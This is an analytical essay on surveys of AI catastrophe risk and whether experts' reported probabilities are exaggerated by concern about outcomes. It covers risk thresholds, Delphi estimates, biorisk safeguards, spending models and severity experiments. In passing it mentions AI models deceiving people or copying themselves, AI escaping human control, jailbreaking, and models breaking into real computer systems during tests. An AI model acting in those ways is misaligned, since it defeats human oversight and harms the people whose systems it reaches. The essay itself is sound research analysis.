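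The two groups disagreed mostly about the longer term. Both thought it very likely (around 90%) that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this partly to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct.

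Different loss ratios could in principle produce a gap of this size. The odds corresponding to 20% are about 208 times the odds corresponding to 0.12%. If everyone privately believed 0.12%, and only the concerned group shifted their reports, by a loss ratio of 208, the two medians would be 20% and 0.12%.

Another of the project's results makes that explanation less plausible. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, so the concerned group's odds were only about 1.6 times as high. A constant loss ratio would have multiplied their odds by 208 on this question too. A real disagreement about timing explains these numbers more simply. The concerned group might dread a disaster in their own lifetimes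 far more than one in the year 2800, and some of the outcomes on the longer list are less terrible than extinction, but their dread would have to fade almost completely to produce so small a gap.

The reasons people gave for changing their forecasts are harder to interpret. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously. A good forecaster should lower a forecast on that news, because precautions reduce the risk. But someone who had given a high number to press for action would also have less reason to give one once action began. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far motives other than accuracy shaped people's beliefs.

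They designed the project to explain a gap in forecasts, and none of the explanations they tested concerned what people thought should be done, but several sceptics volunteered their views on that. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". When the institute asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, so by the second sceptic's standard governments should respond to both forecasts in the same way.

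That sceptic had in effect named an action threshold below 1%. If their own forecast was close to the group's median and they sincerely thought the risk called for action, they can't have applied their full loss ratio to the forecast, since that would have raised it above 50%, though they might have applied a small part of it. Other sceptics may have had much higher thresholds, and the project has no threshold from the concerned group to compare with this one.

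## Surveys that ask what level of risk is acceptable

One of the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration volunteered an action threshold by calling a 1% risk too high. In their 2026 survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked all 111 US national security practitioners for both a probability and an action threshold, so this survey comes closest to providing the data required for the slope test.

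### The respondents and the two questions

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran the survey with help from the Forecasting Research Institute. Funding came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. The think tank had planned from the start to measure how much risk policymakers would take, and its *AI Risk Barometer* page lists their "risk appetites given tradeoffs" among the project's subjects.

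The organisers sent 350 invitations, mostly through professional networks, and paid $150 to each person who finished. Most respondents (87%) had worked for the US government. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who already considered AI an important policy issue. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to sound reasonable.

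The probability question was about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Forty percent of respondents put the chance at 5% or more, including 26% who put it at 10% or more. Most gave a lower figure, typically between 1% and 5%.

On the threshold question, respondents had to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. Thirty-five percent chose a risk level below 1%, and 26% chose 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to answer, which leaves about 15% between 1% and 5%.

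Tkeshelashvili and colleagues paraphrase both questions instead of printing the questionnaire, and they don't say which came first. The order could matter, because someone who has just put the risk at 10% may pick a threshold that fits that estimate. They also paraphrase the threshold question in two ways, in the main text as the most risk that society should accept and in a chart caption as the level of risk at which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable. A respondent who would accept anything below 5% might choose "1% to 5%" under the first wording and the next range up under the second.

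### Who was over their own threshold

Of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, 25 (45%) put the probability in a higher range than their threshold, 9 (16%) put it in the same range, and 22 (39%) put it in a lower range. The headline figure of 61% combines the first two groups, so someone who expects a 1.5% risk and would accept 4% counts towards it. One chart in the report is headed with the claim that most experts place the risk above their threshold, but only 45% clearly did.

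People with very low thresholds were almost certain to be counted in the 61%. The published results suggest that "below 1%" was a single range on both questions. If so, a respondent who chose it as their threshold could not give a lower probability, and even someone who thought an AI catastrophe practically impossible would count as "at" their threshold. Nearly half of those who named a threshold chose that range. If the 56 were typical, about 26 of the 34 people in the 61% would have counted whatever probability they gave. Many of those 26 probably did give a probability of 1% or more, and the 45% figure avoids this problem.

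The other 55 respondents left at least one answer open. The share at or above their thresholds would be 31% if all 55 were below theirs, and 80% if none were.

Respondents whose risk estimate is above the level they would accept also don't necessarily want the United States to slow down. The probability question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, and 72% of respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to the country. A respondent might put the risk at 10% because they expect a hostile state to use AI to make a biological weapon. They might accept only a 1% risk in exchange for American leadership, but still want the US to go faster because they think its leadership would make the attack less likely.

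*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili described the result at the survey's launch as being about the risk of humans losing control of AI. Respondents had answered a separate question about that risk, and their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, far above what most of them gave for a catastrophe.

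### What a stated threshold adds

Because a threshold of 5% is a number, researchers can compare it with the same person's probability estimate, which they can't do with a call for more safety research. In the simple model, a 5% threshold implies a loss ratio of 19.

The survey also asked for something close to a recommendation: how to balance the speed of AI development against safety. In response, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Many respondents therefore gave a probability, a threshold and a piece of advice, so the organisers could check whether anyone put the risk above their own threshold and still favoured speed, but they have not published that comparison. The totals don't show whether anyone did, because all 25 respondents who were clearly over their threshold could be among the roughly 36 who favoured safety.

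The level of risk a person would accept for AI leadership depends on how much they value that leadership and how much they dread a catastrophe. Someone who thinks American leadership would prevent a war with China has reason to accept more risk than someone who thinks it would mainly enrich a few companies. The two might dread a catastrophe equally, and so have equally strong motives to exaggerate its probability in a survey.

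### How exaggeration would affect the 61%

The comparison uses reported probabilities, which may already include some caution. Suppose a respondent would accept a risk of up to 5% and believes the actual risk is 0.3%. If her report is fully loss-driven, she multiplies her odds by 19 and reports 5.4%. Her reported risk would then exceed her threshold, although the risk she believes in is about a seventeenth of it.

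The table shows the lowest credence that puts someone over their own threshold. The half-shifted column is for people who shift the log-odds of their reported probability by half the full amount.

| Threshold | Honest report | Half-shifted report | Fully loss-driven report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.28% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 5.9% |

The effect is largest for people with low thresholds, and "below 1%" was the most popular answer.

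The same answers could mean that about half of these practitioners think the risk is too high, or that few of them do. If everyone answered honestly, the share who believe the risk exceeds their threshold is between 45% and 61%. If everyone's report were fully loss-driven, only people who reported more than 50% would believe this. Only 26% of respondents reported 10% or more, so the share would be at most about a quarter.

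But exaggeration on that scale seems unlikely to be common. A fully loss-driven respondent with a threshold of 1% who reports a 3% risk would actually believe the risk is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,200. That belief would be odd in someone who also thinks, as the median respondent reported, that AI has a one-in-three chance of escaping human control within ten years. This is only weak evidence, because the same respondent could have exaggerated both answers. A smaller exaggeration would be harder to rule out.

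### How thresholds relate to probabilities

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the three shares (45%, 16% and 39%) but no table or correlation linking each respondent's threshold to their probabilities, and nobody else appears to have published one. The Institute for Security and Technology has invited outside researchers to propose further analysis of the data, which could include this comparison.

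The published totals are not enough to show whether people's thresholds and probabilities were related. If the 56 respondents were typical of everyone who answered either question, roughly 40% to 50% would have put the risk in a higher range than their threshold even if the two answers were unrelated. The share would be about 46% if the people with the lowest thresholds always gave the highest probabilities. The actual share, 45%, is consistent with both patterns.

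A researcher with the individual answers could run the slope test. With only 56 people and a similar spread in both answers, the margin of error on the slope would be about ±0.3. That is precise enough to tell fully loss-driven reports (a slope of −1) from unadjusted ones (a slope of 0), but not to detect a slight adjustment. The broad ranges would make the result even less precise, because thresholds of 0.9% and one in a million fall in the same range although the loss ratios they imply differ by a factor of about 9,000.

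Loss-driven reports and honest worry both produce a negative slope, but the survey's timeline forecasts might help to separate them. Respondents forecast when AI would match human intelligence in every domain, and their median best guess was 2032. The severity of a catastrophe gives them no obvious reason to change that date. If people with low thresholds gave higher probabilities of catastrophe but the same dates as everyone else, loss-driven reporting would become a more likely explanation. If they also gave earlier dates, they may hold different beliefs about AI, although general anxiety might affect the dates too.

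### Other surveys that ask about acceptable risk

Few other surveys have asked for a tolerable probability of AI catastrophe. One informal example, *quick polls on agi doom*, asked Effective Altruism Forum readers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Readers gave their probability of doom and then answered, "At what P(doom) is it unacceptable to develop AGI?" Their median probability was 15% and their median threshold was 1%. A fully loss-driven person who gave those two answers would have a credence of about 0.18%. But the medians mean little, because only 12 people estimated the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and between five and seven answered the threshold question.

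One respondent to the poll gave a threshold of 80% and explained in the comments that the doom they had in mind was mostly a fairly benign loss of human control, after which AI might still end poverty and slow ageing. They also feared that a pause might become permanent. About 80% of those who answered a question on definitions didn't count such a loss of control as doom. A threshold of 80% therefore doesn't show indifference to extinction, and researchers can't compare thresholds unless respondents have the same event in mind.

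Polls of the general public have asked about a similar trade-off without using numbers. Public First surveyed Americans for Politico in September 2026, a few days after Coxon and Hubinger's warnings. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported the results in *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026). 43% would accept the US falling behind other countries to make AI systems safer, while 37% would accept the risk to keep the US in the lead.

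| Survey | Harm | Question about acceptable risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths | How much risk to accept for AI leadership | 35% say below 1%, 26% say 5% or more |
| *quick polls on agi doom* | Doom, as each person defines it | Probability at which developing AGI is unacceptable | Median 1% |
| Public First, for Politico | No specific level of harm | Fall behind for safety, or accept risk to lead | 43% fall behind, 37% accept risk |

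In the same poll, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% called the risk large or moderate. So at least 20% of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose to fall behind for the sake of safety. Some of them may have doubted that falling behind would help, and others may call a 2% risk "moderate". A loss ratio can't be calculated from these answers because they don't include numerical probabilities.

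The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the dangers and benefits of AI in separate rounds. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. In the next round, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Neither write-up includes a question about how much risk such benefits would justify.

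A reader could try to work out an answer from the forecasts. Four extra percentage points of risk, multiplied by at least 800 million deaths, comes to at least 32 million expected deaths. Rapid progress would take about 28 years to save 32 million people from the three diseases at the 2050 rate. But the panel also expected rapid progress to add ten years to American life expectancy by 2100, and the reader would have to decide how much that is worth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) formally analyzes what probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. Either way, the threshold depends on the values of whoever does the calculation, so it can't be used to infer the forecasters' own loss ratios.

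Researchers can also borrow a threshold from outside AI. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article about a study in which experts rated AI risks anonymously over three rounds, notes that many risk-management frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable". The advantage of a borrowed threshold is that experts can't adjust it to fit their own probabilities. But because it is the same for everyone, it can't show whether the more cautious experts report higher probabilities.

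### Whether people can name a threshold

A commenter on *quick polls on agi doom* called the question of acceptable risk confused, and compared it to asking what percentage of the world's population you are willing to kill in expectation. The commenter considered a million expected deaths and a billion both monstrous, so it hardly mattered which number a person picked. The poll's creator replied that even a 0.01% chance of extinction means about a million expected deaths, and that AI might save far more people than that by ending poverty or preventing an engineered pandemic. The creator also wondered whether the commenter objected mainly to a few people taking the risk on everyone's behalf, and asked whether a vote at the United Nations would make the risk acceptable.

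The commenter's view is coherent, but it doesn't fit the model behind the slope test. A threshold of zero implies an infinite loss ratio, and someone with that ratio whose reports were driven entirely by losses would report 100% for any danger they thought possible. People who reject the trade altogether are following a moral rule instead of weighing losses. In the national security survey they probably chose "below 1%" or said they were too uncertain, and the results don't separate them from people who weighed the losses and arrived at a low number.

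A more practical objection is that nobody has experience of setting such thresholds, so the answers are close to guesses. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that it may be more urgent to decide which actions should be off-limits whatever the odds. Their respondents agreed much more about those, with 96% saying that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. But people agree more easily when asked to endorse a rule than when asked to choose among ranges, so the contrast doesn't prove that the thresholds are meaningless. About three-quarters of those who answered were willing to name a threshold.

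Khlaaf and West argue that deciding how much harm to human life is acceptable calls for democratic deliberation. On that view, the median of 111 practitioners' thresholds has no special authority. Individual thresholds could still help check reported probabilities, because that check depends only on what each respondent would personally tolerate.

The survey's data could show whether the thresholds are meaningful. If they are, the 25 people who put the risk above their threshold should favour safety over speed more often than the 22 who put it below. If the two groups gave much the same advice, the thresholds were probably guesses. A clear difference would be some evidence that the thresholds are meaningful, though some people may have chosen a threshold to match their advice.

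Repeating the survey would be another way to check whether respondents can treat the probability and the threshold as separate questions. The organisers stopped collecting answers on 15 July 2026, just before several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Tkeshelashvili has said the incidents would have influenced the results. They are a good reason to raise an estimate of the risk, but they don't make 10 million deaths any worse or AI leadership any less valuable. If the same people now gave higher probabilities but kept their old thresholds, that would suggest they can separate the two questions. If their thresholds had also fallen, both answers might partly reflect alarm.

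## Estimates of risk with and without precautions

An expert can think a risk is far above the acceptable level and still doubt that any available policy would reduce it. Asking experts to forecast the same harm with and without a precaution shows how much they expect the precaution to help.

### The difference between the two forecasts

Suppose Mara puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% without a new safety law and 29% with it, while Jonas puts it at 3% without the law and 1% with it. If a survey asked only about the risk without the law, Mara's answer would be ten times Jonas's. But she expects the law to reduce the risk by one percentage point, and he expects it to reduce the risk by two. If they agree on the law's drawbacks and on how bad a catastrophe would be, Jonas has the stronger reason to support it.

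The expected benefit of the precaution is the difference between the forecasts multiplied by the harm of a catastrophe. Loss-driven reporting exaggerates this difference. Suppose an expert believes a precaution would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, and her loss ratio is 19. If she applies it to both forecasts, she reports 28% and 16%. The precaution then seems to remove 12 percentage points of risk instead of one.

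A constant loss ratio shifts both of her reports by the same distance in log-odds, so the precaution roughly halves the odds in her reports, just as it does in her beliefs. Researchers could therefore estimate what proportion of the risk she thinks the precaution would remove, but not how large she thinks the risk is.

This works only if she shifts both forecasts equally. Someone campaigning for the law has a reason to raise the forecast without the law and lower the forecast with it, while an opponent has a reason to make the two forecasts similar.

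### 24 risks in two scenarios

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to use this format for AI. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran in September, October and November 2025.

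The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. They rated only those in their own areas of expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios:

- Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks.
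- Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

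| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 1.9 |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 1.8 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 2.6 |

Competitive dynamics had the lowest probability of these four under business as usual, but precautions reduced it by almost 10 percentage points. That was as much as they reduced the probability of dangerous capabilities, and more than the 7-point reduction for power centralization. A government would put power centralization ahead of competitive dynamics if it had only the business-as-usual estimates, but it might reverse that order if it wanted to achieve the largest reduction in risk.

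These probabilities are much higher than the tournament's forecasts, partly because Saeri and colleagues used a much broader definition of catastrophe. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. Many events that would cost $100 billion would kill nobody. The experts were also specialists in the risks they rated, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

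### How far to trust the reductions

The experts may have had different precautions in mind. Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario briefly because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, would influence the answers. One expert might have imagined voluntary testing by companies, and another strict licensing by governments. If so, part of the variation in their answers comes from the policies they imagined rather than from disagreement about how well any one policy would work.

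The wording also requires experts to assume that the efforts are cost-effective, even if they think most AI regulation is a waste of money. Their answers therefore don't show whether they would support any actual policy.

Average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for each of the 24 risks. That range is surprisingly narrow for problems as different as toxic content and weapons. Some experts may have estimated each reduction separately, but others may have felt that the second answer should be somewhat lower than the first and subtracted a similar amount each time.

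The probability of catastrophe fell by more varied amounts, and it fell most for the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues suggest that those risks may be easier to reduce, that work to reduce them may already be under way, or that higher numbers had more room to fall. They acknowledge that their study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and five still had at least that chance with precautions. Saeri and colleagues conclude that much more action is needed, citing the 10% limit that many risk-management frameworks use. But the estimates for those five were all 11% or 12%. If the experts had raised their odds by about a quarter because the outcomes were so serious, their actual credences for all five would be below 10%, and comparing their estimates with the limit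 would count caution twice.

### Whether concern follows probability

Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to choose up to three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). Loss of consensus reality means that people no longer share a common set of facts.

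Concern therefore only partly follows probability and severity. Three of those five risks were also among the five with the highest average severity. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity but wasn't among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

The difference between the two rankings is weak evidence against loss-driven reporting. The rankings should have been more alike if concern had strongly influenced the probabilities, but different people produced each ranking. Everyone chose their top concerns from all 24 risks, while only specialists rated each risk's severity. A specialist in cyberattacks might be very worried about disinformation without ever having estimated its probability. Overreliance may also lead to harms, such as loneliness or a loss of skills, that were hard to place on the severity scale.

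The data are public, so researchers could compare each specialist's probability for a risk with whether that person chose it as a top concern. Honest answers would also produce a correlation, so finding one wouldn't be evidence of exaggeration.

The responsibility ratings are the closest thing in the study to a recommendation. For nearly every risk, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI 4 or 5 out of 5, and mostly rated governments, regulators and standards bodies the same. These ratings suggest who should act, but not how much they should do. Each rating also combines an actor's obligation to deal with a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the risk. Because the scores are so close to the maximum for almost every risk, they can't show whether experts want more action on the risks they consider most probable.

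### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of biological risk that named specific safeguards, surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose, then estimated it again assuming that AI systems had reached various levels of ability.

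| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and keep the models' weights private so that nobody could remove the protections. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar materials to check their customers and orders. The median expert expected these measures together to cut the annual risk by about two-thirds, or 0.85 percentage points.

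The Forecasting Research Institute's summary reports how much experts thought the safeguards would help, but it doesn't mention asking whether experts supported them. An expert could believe that keeping model weights private would reduce the risk and still oppose doing so, because open models have scientific benefits. The forecasts therefore estimate the safeguards' expected benefit, which the tournament's questions about allocating money left out, but they don't show whether experts recommend the safeguards.

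A forecast that assumes a policy isn't quite an estimate of the policy's effect. An expert might think governments would require DNA screening only after a near-disaster, which would suggest that the danger was high. Her risk forecast with screening would then be higher than if she imagined governments adopting it for no particular reason, and the policy would look less useful than she believes it is.

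Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Participants who stood by their earlier answers should then have raised their risk forecast for 2028 from about 0.3% towards 1.5%.

A later panel gave a lower figure. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, some months after o3's result. Their median probability for a similar but slightly broader event in 2028 was 0.3%. These respondents may have been less worried than the first panel, or may not have known about o3. People may also give a higher probability when they imagine an AI system passing an alarming test than they do after it has passed. If so, a forecast for an imagined future with no precautions may be too high even when the forecaster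 isn't trying to influence anyone.

Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with access to AI to complete three core tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The forecasters also overestimated what novices could do without AI, so fear of AI can't fully explain their errors. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

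### From a probability to a sum of money

Governments often weigh a small reduction in the risk of death against its cost in dollars by finding out what people will pay for safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of around $10 million.

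The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Suppose a research programme would cut that risk by a tenth:

- The reduction is 10% of 0.38%, or 0.038 percentage points.
- At $10 million per life, this is worth 0.00038 × $10 million = $3,800 to each person.
- For 340 million Americans, the total is about $1.3 trillion.

This estimate of the risk was among the lowest in the tournament, and the programme would reduce that risk by only a tenth. Even so, the benefit would justify a very large budget.

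In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley made a similar calculation for a group of real proposals, including better protective equipment, vaccine research, steps to avoid nuclear war and AI safety research. They estimated that these would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. They valued the reduction at $646 billion, using a low value of $7 million per life and discounting the total by 7% a year because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade.

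Shulman and Thornley estimate a 1.85% risk of catastrophe over the decade, but they value the proposals using only the reduction in that risk, 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks the total risk is 0.5% and someone who thinks it is 20% would reach the same answer if they both accepted that reduction.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asked how large the budget for AI should be. Each extra dollar spent on safety lowers the risk of extinction but leaves people with less to live on. People should keep adding to the budget until the next dollar would be worth as much to them in ordinary spending as in greater safety. At that point, if s is the share of national income that goes to safety,

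s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with deliberately cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life. The last figure is $10 million per life divided by what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three values gives 1.8%, the share of its income that the country should spend on AI safety.

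In his full model, each extra dollar achieves less as the budget grows. The main version assumes that the danger comes after ten years, that unlimited spending could remove half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would achieve half of that. The table shows the best budget for different levels of risk. The figures for 0.3% and 20% come from solving his equation with his other values unchanged.

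| Risk of extinction | Best annual spending, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 46% |

The best budget falls to zero at a risk of about 0.24%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and how well spending works. The best budget averaged 8.1% of national income, though it was zero in a third of the simulations. Gilson (2026) reports that 1% of US national income would be more than $310 billion a year, and quotes Jones as saying the right amount is far more than people spend now.

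### Why "spend more" reveals so little

Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for a decade of work on AI safety and governance. If that money would remove a tenth of the risk, the action threshold for spending it, C/(eL), is about 0.003%, or 1 in 34,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% is more than 100 times that threshold, and the median of 25% among the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 is more than 8,000 times it. Members of both groups could sincerely recommend spending the money, and so could a person who believes the risk is 0.1% and reports 10%. Readers can therefore infer as little about a person's credence from a call for more spending as they could from the answer "more" in the surveys of AI researchers.

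Asking experts for an amount instead of "more" or "less" would help, since the best budget in Jones's model rises with the risk. But in the full equation, the risk appears only multiplied by other quantities. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and that spending could remove at most a fifth of it should choose the same budget, 5.9% of national income, as someone who thinks the risk is 0.4% and that spending could remove half. Halving the value of life also has the same effect as halving the risk. Researchers therefore can't infer an expert's risk estimate from the budget unless they also ask about the other quantities.

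Exaggeration does more damage when an official is choosing the size of the budget. If a loss-driven expert believes the risk is 2% but reports 28%, an official who uses the reported figure in Jones's equation would set the budget at 49% of national income instead of 23%.

### Objections to the calculation

These calculations depend on how much risk the money would remove, which nobody has measured. If $10 billion would remove only a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, the action threshold would rise from 0.003% to 0.3%, just below the superforecasters' estimate. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimated reduction of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds consistent with what we know, and judging that their proposals would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems reasonable for a package that includes vaccines and protective equipment, which have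 worked before. The effect of research on controlling AI systems more capable than people is harder to judge. An expert could believe the danger is great and still expect the money to achieve nothing. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce or which precautions would work.

Whether a precaution is worth funding also depends on who pays. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds Jones's main conclusion hard to dispute, but notes that he doesn't specify who would do the spending. A country that pays for safety protects other countries too, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 points. By their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. An expert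 might therefore oppose a national programme but support an international one without changing their estimate of the risk.

Precautions can do harm as well as cost money. Shulman and Thornley note that very cautious regulation of new technology could deprive people of cures. The research programme in the example lowered each person's risk of death by 0.038 percentage points. If a precaution with the same benefit also delayed medical progress enough to raise that risk by 0.038 points, it would save no lives overall. This is a stronger objection to pausing AI than to funding safety research, and Jones's model covers only spending. In earlier work on whether to develop AI at all, he found that people might rationally accept fairly large risks of extinction if AI would also make them live longer.

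Another objection is that agencies estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, typically by studying what people pay to avoid a danger of about 1 in 10,000. Scaling that up to a 1% risk gives $100,000 per person, more than the average American's share of a year's national income, and most people couldn't pay it. Jones's full model partly allows for this, because each dollar becomes more valuable as people have fewer left. The $3,800 in the research example is less open to this objection, since it pays for a risk reduction of about 4 in 10,000.

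Timing can change the answer even more. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers the period up to 2100, and US agencies give less weight to later benefits. If all the deaths would happen 75 years from now, the $1.3 trillion benefit shrinks to about $141 billion at a discount rate of 3% a year, and to about $8 billion at 7%. US government guidance has told agencies to use both rates. At 7%, a $10 billion programme that removed a tenth of the risk would no longer be worth its cost.

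Concern for future generations would move the answer in the opposite direction. Jones's main version counts only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the best budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of national income. Shulman and Thornley discuss a more extreme view, on which the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Someone who holds this view could support enormous sacrifices for a tiny reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on it because most voters would reject the sacrifices. But an expert who holds it might answer "much more" to a question about safety spending while believing that the chance of extinction is one in a million.

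## Experiments that change the stakes or the belief

A survey can only compare people who already differ in how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they dread it. In an experiment, researchers can change one and try to hold the other fixed. Some have made an imaginary outcome worse without changing the evidence about its likelihood, then checked whether people's probability estimates rose. Others have changed people's estimates and checked whether their decisions changed too.

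### Sour apples and poisonous apples

In 1990, Weber and a colleague ran experiments in which people read that they had a "slight chance" of some illness and wrote down the probability they thought this meant. Those who thought they were equally prone to skin cancer and stomach trouble gave a higher probability when the illness was skin cancer. Weber explains this by asymmetric loss, since underestimating the chance of cancer is the more harmful mistake.

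When a probability is given as a vague phrase, other explanations are possible. Harris's (2009) doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, discusses the possibility that listeners suspect doctors of softening bad news. They would then take "slight" to mean a higher probability when the illness is serious, to correct for the doctor's tact.

*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) avoided this problem by showing participants the odds as a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, too many to count quickly. Each cell stood for an apple tree. Some participants read that the yellow trees bore fatally poisonous fruit, and others that the fruit was merely sour. Everyone then estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter, picking at random, would take an apple from a yellow tree. Both groups did this for the same three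 grids, in which under 5%, half and over 90% of the trees were yellow.

The table covers these experiments and the later ones in the thesis. The differences are in percentage points, calculated from the test statistics Harris reports.

| Experiment | People analysed | What differed | Difference in average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 73 | Poisonous or sour apples | 5 points |
| Orchard, exact repeat | 100 | Poisonous or sour apples | 3 points |
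| Orchard, new colours and proportions | 227 | Poisonous or sour apples | 3 points |
| Falling bomb | 61 | City or empty fields | None reliable |
| Falling bomb, map with a grid | 110 | City or empty fields | None reliable |
| Poisoned orchard | 192 | Farmer can or can't act | 3 points |
| Air force training site | 205 | Town or wasteland | 4 points if the air force can still choose, otherwise none reliable |

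People gave higher estimates for poisonous apples in all three orchard experiments, but the effect was small. Severity explained 9% of the variation in people's answers in the first experiment, 4% in the second and 2% in the third. The second and third results only just reached statistical significance.

The shift was also far smaller than fully loss-driven reporting would produce. Moving from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by about 1.2, and most people would consider a poisoned child much more than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. A fully loss-driven participant who considered it 19 times as bad would have reported 95% instead of 50%.

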